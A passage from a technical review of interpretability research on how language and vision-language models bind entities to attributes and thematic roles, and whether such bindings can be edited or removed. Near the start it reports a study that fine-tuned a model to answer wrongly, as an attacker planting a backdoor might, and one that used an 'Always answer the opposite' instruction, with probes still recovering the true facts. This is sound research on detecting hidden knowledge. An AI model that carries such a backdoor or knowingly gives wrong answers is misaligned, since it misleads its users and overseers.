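Feng and colleagues trained the probes on plain template sentences, then tested them on harder texts, which were short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the templates and its Spanish translations of those stories. Each text gave a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people. For comparison, the researchers also asked the probed model about each fact directly.

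They then tried to make the model answer wrongly. In one test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might to plant a backdoor. The table gives the share of texts with all six facts correct. The number in brackets is the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct facts in the output divided by the number of distinct facts that appear in either the output or the true list.

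| Text | Asking the model | Reading with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% (1.00) | 97% (0.99) |
| Template sentences, told to answer the opposite | 7% (0.49) | 98% (0.99) |
| English stories | 93% (0.98) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish stories | 40% (0.78) | 26% (0.78) |
| Spanish stories, after fine-tuning on wrong answers | 0% (0.00) | 9% (0.68) |

Under normal conditions, asking the model works as well as using the probes, or better. When the model answers wrongly, the probes still recover most of the facts. The result with the opposite instruction is perhaps less surprising, because a model can hardly give the opposite of an answer it hasn't worked out. The fine-tuned model is a better test. It got every Spanish question wrong, yet the probes still recovered most of the correct pairs, though rarely all six facts from a text.

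Fine-tuning changed the answers completely but left much of the underlying binding intact, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that a relation has been removed. However, probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, and Feng and colleagues didn't edit the binding IDs in the fine-tuned model to test whether its answers still depended on them.

In a third test, the text stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes lost accuracy when the stated gender contradicted the stereotype, but the probes lost much less. The bias therefore seems to enter partly when the model binds the words and partly when it answers.

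The readout is also less reliable with more people or unusual word order. With three people, the matching scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding. They also tested texts that introduce Alice and Bob, then name the country where "the latter" lives before the country where "the former" lives. The probes got both countries right in only 44% of these texts. Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing purely by order would give zero, so the subspace appears to mix the true pairs with the order of mention. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to one person, and requiring one country per person raised the score to 76%.

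### What an ID exchange means for removal

Swapping two IDs changes which attribute is paired with which entity but leaves the entities and attributes themselves intact. The model still recognises the names and can still infer Paris from France, which the capitals task requires. A relation in a text can therefore be changed without destroying either of the things it connects.

Exchanging IDs also does well on the requirement that facts which follow from the edited one should change too. Feng and Steinhardt gave the larger LLaMA-65b the same texts, and added to the question a list of which colour the person living in each city likes. To say which colour Alice likes, the model has to go from Alice to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to the colour. Exchanging either the names' or the countries' IDs cut agreement with the original text from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both restored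 it.

Exchanging the two IDs always replaces two facts rather than deleting one, so the model now places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Giving both pairs the same ID is closer to deletion, but then the model can't tell where either person lives and guesses between the two cities.

To delete only Alice's home, an editor could move France's ID to a distant point that no person's ID matches. This is plausible because the IDs lie in a continuous space, but neither study tried it. When Feng and Steinhardt placed IDs at new points, they always moved the name and the country together. We don't know what the model would do with a person who has no matching country. Its output might be that the text doesn't give Alice's home, or it might be a city. The accuracy score wouldn't distinguish these outcomes, because it compares only the cities that the text implies.

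The studies also didn't measure whether an edit spares a person's other relations. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France, works as a nurse and likes apples, and the model gives all three attributes her ID. The theory predicts that changing the ID at Alice's name would break all three links, while changing it at "France" would break only the link to France. But the editing experiments never tested a second fact about the same person, and the studies used the texts with six facts only for reading, not editing.

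Both studies look at how the model stores and uses IDs, but neither explains how it assigns them. Each of these edits affects only one prompt and changes no weights, so it can't remove anything the model learned in training.

### Binding in images

Models that take both images and text appear to use similar tags. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B a picture of two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. They told it in text that the green object contained item P and the red object item I, then asked what the sphere contained. To answer, the model had to connect the sphere in the picture with the words "green object" and then with item P.

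Exchanging the estimated IDs of the two objects in the image cut accuracy from 100% to between 0% and 5%, as did exchanging those of the two items in the text. Exchanging both pairs brought accuracy back to at least 95%. Exchanging the IDs of the colour words left every answer correct, but Saravanan and colleagues never asked about the colours after the edit, so it might have done nothing. If it did change the tie to the colour, it left the tie between object and item intact, which would make it the clean edit that the language studies lack.

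In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) placed one object in each of four rows and labelled the rows with symbols such as & and @. They then moved the objects' activations between images and into different rows. When asked what was in row @, Qwen2.5-VL 7B named the object that had come from row @ in the other image 98% of the time, and the object now next to the symbol only 2% of the time. The moved activations evidently still linked each object to its original row.

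In many cases, the tag may encode where the object is. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied seven vision-language models and found such tags, which they call position IDs. On realistic pictures of two animals, editing these IDs made the models name the colour of the wrong animal, with a success rate above 79% in every model. The IDs were less distinct when objects in a picture shared features such as colour, and the models made more binding errors on those pictures. The objects in the study by Saravanan and colleagues always appeared in the same places, so the IDs found in that study could also encode position.

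Vision transformers that process only images have a different binding problem. They divide an image into small square patches and must determine which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to predict from two patches' vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, which learns from unlabelled images, the probe was 90.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". On MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the probe was only 76.3% accurate, so the signal seems to depend on the training task.

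Li and colleagues assume that each patch's vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, much like the content and ID vectors in text. When they shuffled the binding part among patches, the model's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They caution that the probe may not separate the two parts cleanly.

The signal is also less specific to individual objects than the 90% suggests. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that it weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart. The probe correctly joined 97.5% of the patch pairs within the smallest objects, but only 61.6% within the largest. The part of the signal that doesn't fade with distance mostly tracks the object's class. The probe can therefore classify patches from two different dogs as bound, and erasing the signal for one dog might disturb the other.

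## How does the model find the bound item when it is asked?

Swapping two binding IDs makes a language model place Alice in Bob's city, so its answers depend on these IDs. This doesn't explain how the model, when asked about Alice, finds one particular word earlier in the text. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the binding IDs of two tokens. Later studies have traced much of the lookup and suggest that a model can find the same item in several ways.

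### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for ordering IDs in Llama2-7B, which are tags that number items by their place in the text. Each text put seven objects in seven boxes, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with a phrase to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". They took the model's vector for the box's letter in that last phrase from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

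In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes lay along one direction in the order they appeared in the text, regardless of their letters. A box's position along this direction gives its ordering ID.

To test whether the model uses the ordering ID, the researchers pushed the first box's vector along the direction in equal steps. In the example above, the first step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and the second changed it to map. The next four steps gave map again, then string, watch and meat, skipping the coat, which was fourth in the order. This makes sense if each ordering ID covers a range of values, because two consecutive steps can then land in the same range, or one step can jump over a range.

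The direction tracks order rather than token position. Adding filler words before the list moved every later token but hardly changed the values. The direction also seems to contain little information about the relation itself. In another test, the texts mentioned an object and a box together without relating them, as in the bell and Box F "are scattered around". The ordering IDs of the object and the box still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. Erasing an ordering ID might therefore stop the model from finding the coffee without removing the information that the coffee is *in* the box.

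### The lookback mechanism

The model still has to match the tag in the question with the tag in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a general pattern for this, which they call a lookback:

1. A token early in the text holds some reference information, such as an ordering ID. This is the source reference.
2. Attention copies the source reference to a later token that holds something worth retrieving. The copy is the address, and the information stored beside it is the payload.
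3. Attention also copies the source reference to a token near the end of the prompt. This copy is the pointer.
4. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The match directs the head to the right token, and the head brings the payload forward.

Prakash and colleagues studied this using short stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

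In this account, the model first gives Bob, the bottle and the beer the ordering ID "first", each within its own category. It copies Bob's and the bottle's IDs to the token "beer" as addresses. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their IDs also reach the last token of the prompt as pointers. These pointers match the addresses at "beer" but retrieve only the beer's ordering ID as the payload. In a second lookback, the model uses that ID as a pointer to the same token and retrieves the word "beer".

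The best evidence for this comes from patching the last token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup, and the right answer is coffee. A second story introduces Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the right answer there is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the second story into the original story. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. Tea is the first drink in the second story, so at those layers the last token must hold something like "first drink" and not the name of a drink.

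Other patches located the rest of the mechanism:

| Information | Where it sits | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of the character and the container | Their own tokens | 20–34 |
| Copies of those IDs, with the drink's ordering ID | The drink's token | 33–38 |
| Ordering ID of the right drink | Last token | 34–52 |
| Name of the right drink | Last token | From 56 |

To get the result in the first row, the researchers had to hold the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise the swap changed both the address and the pointer, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same. An edit to Bob's ordering ID at his name would come too late after about layer 34, because the model has already copied the ID to other tokens.

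Evidence also suggests that the model doesn't store a completed binding at the entity's token. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave each of two entities its own colours and trained probes to read them at one entity's token. The probes read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model rereads the binding from its source when a question needs it.

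### Position, names and direct pointers

Ordering IDs explain answers well when the text has only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models also rely on other signals. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." When the model answers a question about it, the last token could hold any of the following:

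- the number of the right clause, which is the positional mechanism
- the name in the question, which the model then looks up in the text, called the lexical mechanism
- a direct pointer to the answer's own token, called the reflexive mechanism.

A question such as "Who loves tea?" requires something like the reflexive mechanism. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the token "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea that comes after it. But the token "tea" can hold a pointer to Tim. Attention can copy this pointer to the word "tea" in the question, and from there to the last token.

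In normal text, all these signals lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a second prompt that would separate them. The original prompt asks what Tim loves. The second says "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's activations from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer then depends on which signal the model follows:

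| Signal | What it finds in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann's clause | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |
| The patch has no effect | Tim's clause | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried over the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an answer such as "cod", which didn't appear in the original text. The model didn't give that answer when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. So at the earlier layer, the last token held a pointer that works only if the word is in the text.

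They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, using ten tasks on subjects such as boxes, concerts and laboratory experiments. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Many of the other answers there came from clauses near the right one. The model mostly used the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in its clause, and the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last.

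Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives clause i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve that widens in the middle of the list. Each bracket equals one if the statement inside it is true and zero otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the clause.

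The researchers fitted this formula to Gemma-2-2B on the concert task, using thousands of combinations of the three clauses. The formula's predictions were 95% similar to the model's. This figure compares full probability distributions after patching, not how often the formula gave the right answer. A formula that used only the exact position scored 44%, below the 50% for treating all clauses as equally likely.

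The mix of signals also depends on how a model represents position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reports that the positional signal had the largest share in all 13 models that use rotary position embeddings uniformly in every layer. In the nine models that vary the position encoding between layers, the lexical or reflexive signal had the largest share. The positional share was 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

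To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that shared a training recipe. Some had no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. A probe read ordering IDs with 83% accuracy in these models and 95% in models that had the encoding in every layer, but it read which object belonged to which box with about 99% accuracy in both. Erasing ordering IDs could therefore have quite different effects in two models that answer the same questions correctly.

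### Erasing one signal might not be enough

If several signals point to the same item, the model may still be able to find it through another signal after one is erased. A direct test would be to erase one pair's ordering ID, leave its lexical and reflexive signals intact, and check whether the model can still retrieve the pair, then do the same for each of the other signals. Nobody appears to have run this test.

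Some experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues come close. In one, they patched in a lexical or reflexive pointer to a word that wasn't in the text. The model relied on position instead, and its answers were scattered around the clause that the positional signal pointed to. This shows that position can be a backup, although an unreliable one in the middle of a long list. But they replaced the signals with others and didn't erase the original binding.

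For questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", they also blocked the last token's attention to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to the token just after "medicine" as well reduced it to 8%, although blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The second token evidently holds a copy that matters mainly when the first is unavailable, so testing each location separately would have made it seem unimportant.

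The direction of the question also mattered. For questions whose answer came first in its clause, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers blocked the question's key word from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that mention. For questions whose answer came later in the clause, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the key word from attending to every entity in the text. This fits their account, in which a lexical signal can come directly from the question but the model has to retrieve a reflexive pointer from the text. An edit that stops the model from answering "Who loves tea?" might therefore leave it able to answer "What does Tim love?"

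Dawlah and colleagues set the top ten directions of a subspace called J-space to zero and compared the effect with erasing random directions. In two of three models, the erasure did no specific damage to binding. In Gemma-3-27B, erasing the directions at the entity's token caused a binding-specific loss of 0.275, while accuracy on the concepts stayed at 0.92. Erasing them at the end of the sentence had no such effect. So in at least one model, an erasure can damage bindings while largely sparing the concepts, but they didn't test whether it can damage one binding and spare the rest.

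Even if an editor could find every signal for one pair, the signals might overlap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for separating the features an attention head matches between queries and keys. In tests on small attention heads that had to match two known features, the method found a separate subspace for each feature if the head had enough dimensions. Otherwise, the features were in superposition and their parts interacted. The paper leaves open how often this happens in real language models.

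### When the text cancels a binding

A text can also end a relation, for example by saying that someone took an object out of a box. The evidence suggests that the models tested so far mostly leave the old bindings in place and work out the change when they are asked a question. If they updated their bindings as they read, such a sentence would remove the relation cleanly without any editing.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how a model tracks items that are swapped between boxes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and asks what Box R contains. The model could update both bindings right after the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and redirect the question from Box R's ID to Box S's, which leads to the sock.

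Patching supported the second explanation. Activations from the last token of the prompt affected the answer more strongly and consistently than those from the end of the swap sentence, which had only a limited effect. The model also retrieved the sock from its original mention.

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Shifting the binding ID in the queries of one group of these heads switched their attention to the other pair in 47% of cases. Shifting the IDs in the keys as well reduced this to 12%, because the queries and keys matched again. The two Llama models in the study relied more on the keys, and the effect was weak in the larger Gemma model. Oh and Demberg caution that their set may omit backup heads.

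Taking an object out of a box more closely resembles removing a relation. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that described seven boxes and then gave instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. They found no running record of the boxes' contents. At the last token of the prompt, probes identified the objects in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% on the objects mentioned in the text.

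CodeLlama-13B bound an object added to a box later in the text much as it bound the objects in the opening description. It used partly different attention heads in the two cases but passed ordering information through much the same subspace.

The model handled removal differently. When the text included "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model added a tag to the word "jar" that made it less likely to name a jar later. Probes could read which object had left which box at both the object's token and the box's number, but only the tag at the object affected the answer. When Tang and colleagues erased that tag in an early layer, the model again listed the jar among the contents of Box 2. This means the link between the jar and the box had survived the removal, and the tag was only suppressing the jar in the answer.

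Because the tag is on the object, it also isn't specific to one box. The model should wrongly leave the object out of other boxes too, and Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations to check this. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes it from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
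| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

Clean removal fails most clearly in the two-pill example, where taking one pill out of its box also hides the other. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and both models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

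Erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. For the peach, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to infer that the peach went into Box 0 after leaving Box 1, and erasing the tag doesn't provide that order.

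## Where do networks record who did what to whom?

In the examples so far, the two entities in each relation were different kinds of thing. People live in cities and boxes contain jars, so a model that links the right pair can hardly get the direction wrong. But in "The dog chased the cat", either animal could have done the chasing, so a model has to link both animals to the event and record which one was the chaser.

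In "The dog chased the cat", linguists call the dog the agent and the cat the patient. These thematic roles differ from grammatical roles such as subject and object. "The cat was chased by the dog" has a different subject but the same agent. "The cat chased the dog" has the same grammar as the first sentence, but the agent and patient are swapped.

Early work looked for grammatical relations in attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that one attention head in BERT, an early language model from Google, linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. Always choosing the word at a fixed distance was 40.0% accurate. No single head captured grammar as a whole.

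### Sentence vectors and attention heads

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* whether models learn thematic roles just from predicting words. They took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and wrote variants of each. Some variants keep the roles but change the grammar ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), while others reverse the roles and keep the grammar ("The author saved the lawyer").

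They ran these sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. From each model they took one vector per sentence, at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that comes before the text. In all four models, the original sentence's vector was more similar to that of the variant with reversed roles than to that of the variant with the same roles. The 117 people who rated the sentences instead found the variant with the same roles more similar to the original. They judged "The author saved the lawyer" to be about as different from the original as a sentence that reversed the roles, changed the grammar and replaced the words with near-synonyms.

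Overall similarity might not reveal the roles if only a few of a vector's numbers encode them. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers, which can pick out whichever numbers help. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each classifier took the difference between two sentence vectors and predicted whether the sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

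Most classifiers scored below 60%, and chance was 50%. The best layer was in GPT-2 and averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out. For comparison, 70.3% of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

The researchers got better results when they repeated the test on each of BERT's 144 attention heads, using only the attention weights between the main words. They couldn't do this with the other three models because their tokens attend only to earlier ones. BERT's best head reached 79% accuracy, which hardly changed with how much the two constructions differed. In this head, the verb and the gift attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions, whatever the grammatical position of the two people.

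Newer models seem to have much clearer role information in their residual streams. Dawlah and colleagues varied an entity's role and its position in the sentence independently, across active, passive and other constructions. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models, linear probes told agents from patients almost perfectly, even for noun pairs not in the training data. These probes had an easier task, because they read one entity's role and didn't have to compare two sentences, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the models.

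Zhang and McCoy's probes also identified subjects, verbs and objects accurately, but their sentences all had the same form, so the probes could have relied on word order. Their patching experiment mixed active and passive sentences. They gave the model "the linguist will see the student" and had it complete "the student will be seen by the". Patching in activations from a sentence with a different agent shifted the answer to that agent. But the model could also have answered correctly by naming the person not yet mentioned in the second sentence, so the experiment is weak evidence about roles.

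### Does the model use the role information?

An attention weight shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it copies or whether later layers use that information. Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to a token that only separates passages of text. Their gradient measurements suggested that changing this attention would barely affect the output. Denning and colleagues left open whether BERT uses the role information in its attention heads.

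Two later studies looked for the components that models depend on to process roles. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". The first should continue with a destination, such as "office", and the second with an instrument, such as "truck". For each role, they estimated how much every connection in the model contributed to the right continuation.

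In Pythia-1B, about 20 attention heads and MLP layers accounted for roughly 90% of the total, and different roles used largely different components. This is less striking because the researchers kept only the 200 strongest connections, which left circuits of 31 to 36 components. The prompts also differ in their preposition, so part of each circuit may respond to the word "to" or "with" rather than to the role. Aljaafari and colleagues found that the circuits' structure changed fairly smoothly during training, while the share of the model's performance that a circuit could reproduce alone rose and fell sharply, so a circuit can evidently exist when the model makes little use of it.

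In the other study, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and identified MLP neurons whose activity distinguished one role from the others. They removed these neurons by setting their weights to zero, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" and scored the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The table shows how removing each role's neurons changed the score for that role, in percentage points.

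| Parameters, without embeddings | Agent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |

The largest model got better at identifying agents after losing its "agent neurons". Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models spread role information more widely, and that these neurons had begun to interfere with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia models showed a similar trend for agents. The models were fine-tuned after the removal, so they may also have learned to find agents in another way.

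### Attention heads that assign abstract roles

There is stronger causal evidence for a simpler kind of role. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B on short sequences that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. For example, after "cup river cup" and "lamp stone lamp", "door apple" should continue with "door". The words were arbitrary, so the model had to work out the rule from which words repeated. It was right 95% of the time.

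A and B aren't thematic roles, but like "agent" they can apply to any word. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads that handle them:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. They attend to the match and mainly copy its position, not the word itself. This marks the third word as A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the marked words in the examples and predict whether an A or a B comes next.
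3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that fills the predicted role in the unfinished sequence. This is similar to a lookback, with the role as the pointer.

To test the first two kinds of head, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Cup" is an A in "cup river cup" and a B in "river cup cup". Patching the heads' outputs from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the other rule's answer. The third word was "cup" both times, so the patch must have changed the role and not the word. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished sequence.

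The model also needed these heads to answer correctly. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers switched off more of the highest-scoring heads of any one kind. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all the heads before it reached zero. The role information wasn't completely abstract, though, because the outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contained some information about the words.

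Whether a model learns such roles depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same two rules. They averaged the activations at the third word for each rule, then subtracted one rule's average and added the other's. This almost never produced the other rule's answer in models trained on 200 examples, which hadn't learned the task, but it always did in models trained on 100,000 examples. These models had symbol abstraction heads, but applied the rule to new words differently from Llama.

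The most relevant result for editing is that models can do well without depending much on abstract roles. In one version of the training data, each word always played the same role, so the word alone identified the role. Models trained on this data scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but exchanging the role vectors almost never produced the other rule's answer. Li and Webb found a weaker version of this effect for binding. In sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", exchanging the binding IDs worked 100% of the time after varied training, but only 44% of the time when each word had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute.

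Ordinary text has similar regularities, since dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs. A model could lose the information about who chased whom in "The dog chased the cat" and still guess the chaser from the nouns. A fair test of whether an edit has removed that information must include unlikely events.

### Two characters on one token

A model may also leave role or binding information unused because it has another copy elsewhere. Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments, in which Bob's tokens also held Alice's trait, are the clearest example. An ordinary probe learns one "tall" direction and applies it at every token. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" might have different directions, so they built a probe that could learn several.

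Their multi-slot probe contains several linear classifiers, called slots. Each slot k gives every possible trait a score, zₖ. A separate component, the router, decides how much weight, αₖ, each slot gets when the probe is looking for a particular character's trait at a particular token. The prediction is

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖzₖ)

where softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The researchers didn't tell the slots what to specialise in. They trained the probe on layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, using the full stops in descriptions that each implied one of 15 traits.

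With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of the traits of all the characters described so far. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, and four slots to 56.3%. One slot specialised in the character currently being described, and another in the one just before. Accuracy was much lower for most earlier characters, but the first character's traits stayed readable throughout the text. The same two main slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters.

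The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two slots read from nearly unrelated directions. The prior-entity slot also isn't simply a rotated version of the current-entity slot, because traits that were similar in one slot weren't reliably similar in the other (a correlation of 0.34). The prior-entity slot resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, because erasing "this character is tall" could leave most of the copy of that trait at the next character intact.

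Bogdan and Lindsey then tested which questions each slot helps to answer:

| Question | Changing the character's own tokens | Changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | Almost no effect |
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer | Shifts the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Shifts the answer |

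For "Who came after Alice?", they patched the tokens of later characters so that the model would treat a different character as the one following Alice. Patching the keys had more effect than patching the values. This suggests that the model finds Bob, the character after Alice, because his tokens have a key that amounts to "the previous character is Alice".

The model seems to answer the question about opposite traits differently. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the researchers added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool" and subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the opposite change made it less likely. The intervention worked on the input to the MLP layers but not on the keys and values, so the MLP layers apparently compare the two traits at Bob's token. The corresponding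 test on Alice's tokens was inconclusive because changes in either direction made "yes" more likely.

Suppose an editor tries to remove from a model the fact that Alice is tall, by using a probe to find the trait at Bob's tokens and erasing it there. The model would probably still name Alice when asked who is tall, because it reads the answer from Alice's tokens. The edit might instead damage the model's ability to compare Alice with Bob. It would still seem to have worked, because the probe would no longer detect the trait at Bob's tokens.

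Dawlah and colleagues steered models by pushing activations along a direction in J-space meant to represent a role, then asked questions such as "Who treated someone?" The push changed the answers in two of their three models. But it reduced the difference between sentences with the doctor as agent and sentences with the doctor as patient no more than control pushes did. An edit can therefore change a model's answers about a role without changing the underlying role assignment.

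### Two facts that share a word

Many open models misread statements like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Such a statement makes it harder for a model to rely on separate tokens, because "food" is the first word that can be linked to both people and what they do with it. Bogdan and Lindsey paired this sentence with a similar one about drinks and had each model complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Guessing between "food" and "drinks" would give 50% accuracy. A model that stored one link for each object and guessed the other could reach 75%.

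Models did much better when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold a separate link to the food. The difficulty therefore seems to come from putting two links on one word rather than two people in one sentence. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could avoid the problem by restating the facts separately.

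Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro might succeed without that step, but tested none of them. The models could have one direction for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", both at the word "food". They could use slots at that word to keep each person with the right verb. Or they could store one link at "food" and the other at the next token, in which case erasing everything at "food" would remove only one of the two facts.

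## Do models mark the relation as well as the entity?

A binding ID links an attribute to an entity but doesn't record which relation connects them. Removing Alice's home while keeping her birthplace requires something in the activations that distinguishes the two relations.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, argue that models mark the relation as well as the entity. In their account, the activation at each attribute holds two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation, like a cell in a spreadsheet. They call this the cell-based binding representation. It adds a second dimension to the ordering IDs they had found earlier.

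### Texts with four relations per entity

Each text describes three entities under four relations, and all twelve attributes are the same type. In one text, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, while a radio and a chair are each linked to four other countries. Four more domains cover cities, jobs, objects and ties between people, such as spouse and boss. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the plain sentences as short stories, 1,000 for each domain.

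The researchers labelled every attribute with an entity index and a relation index, numbering entities and relations in the order the text introduces them. Mexico is [1, 1] and Jordan is [1, 2]. The country that designed the radio is [2, 2], even if the story mentions it before the country that made the radio.

They then took the activations at the attributes from layer 15 of the 32 layers in Llama3-8B-Instruct and predicted the two indices with partial least squares. This method finds the directions along which the activations vary most closely with the indices. It gives a matrix W that turns an activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a short list of coordinates, Wh.

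Two to five coordinates were enough for a nearly perfect fit. On a plot of the first two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities in order along one direction and relations in order along another. Results for Qwen3-8B were much the same. In both models, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

### Moving around the grid

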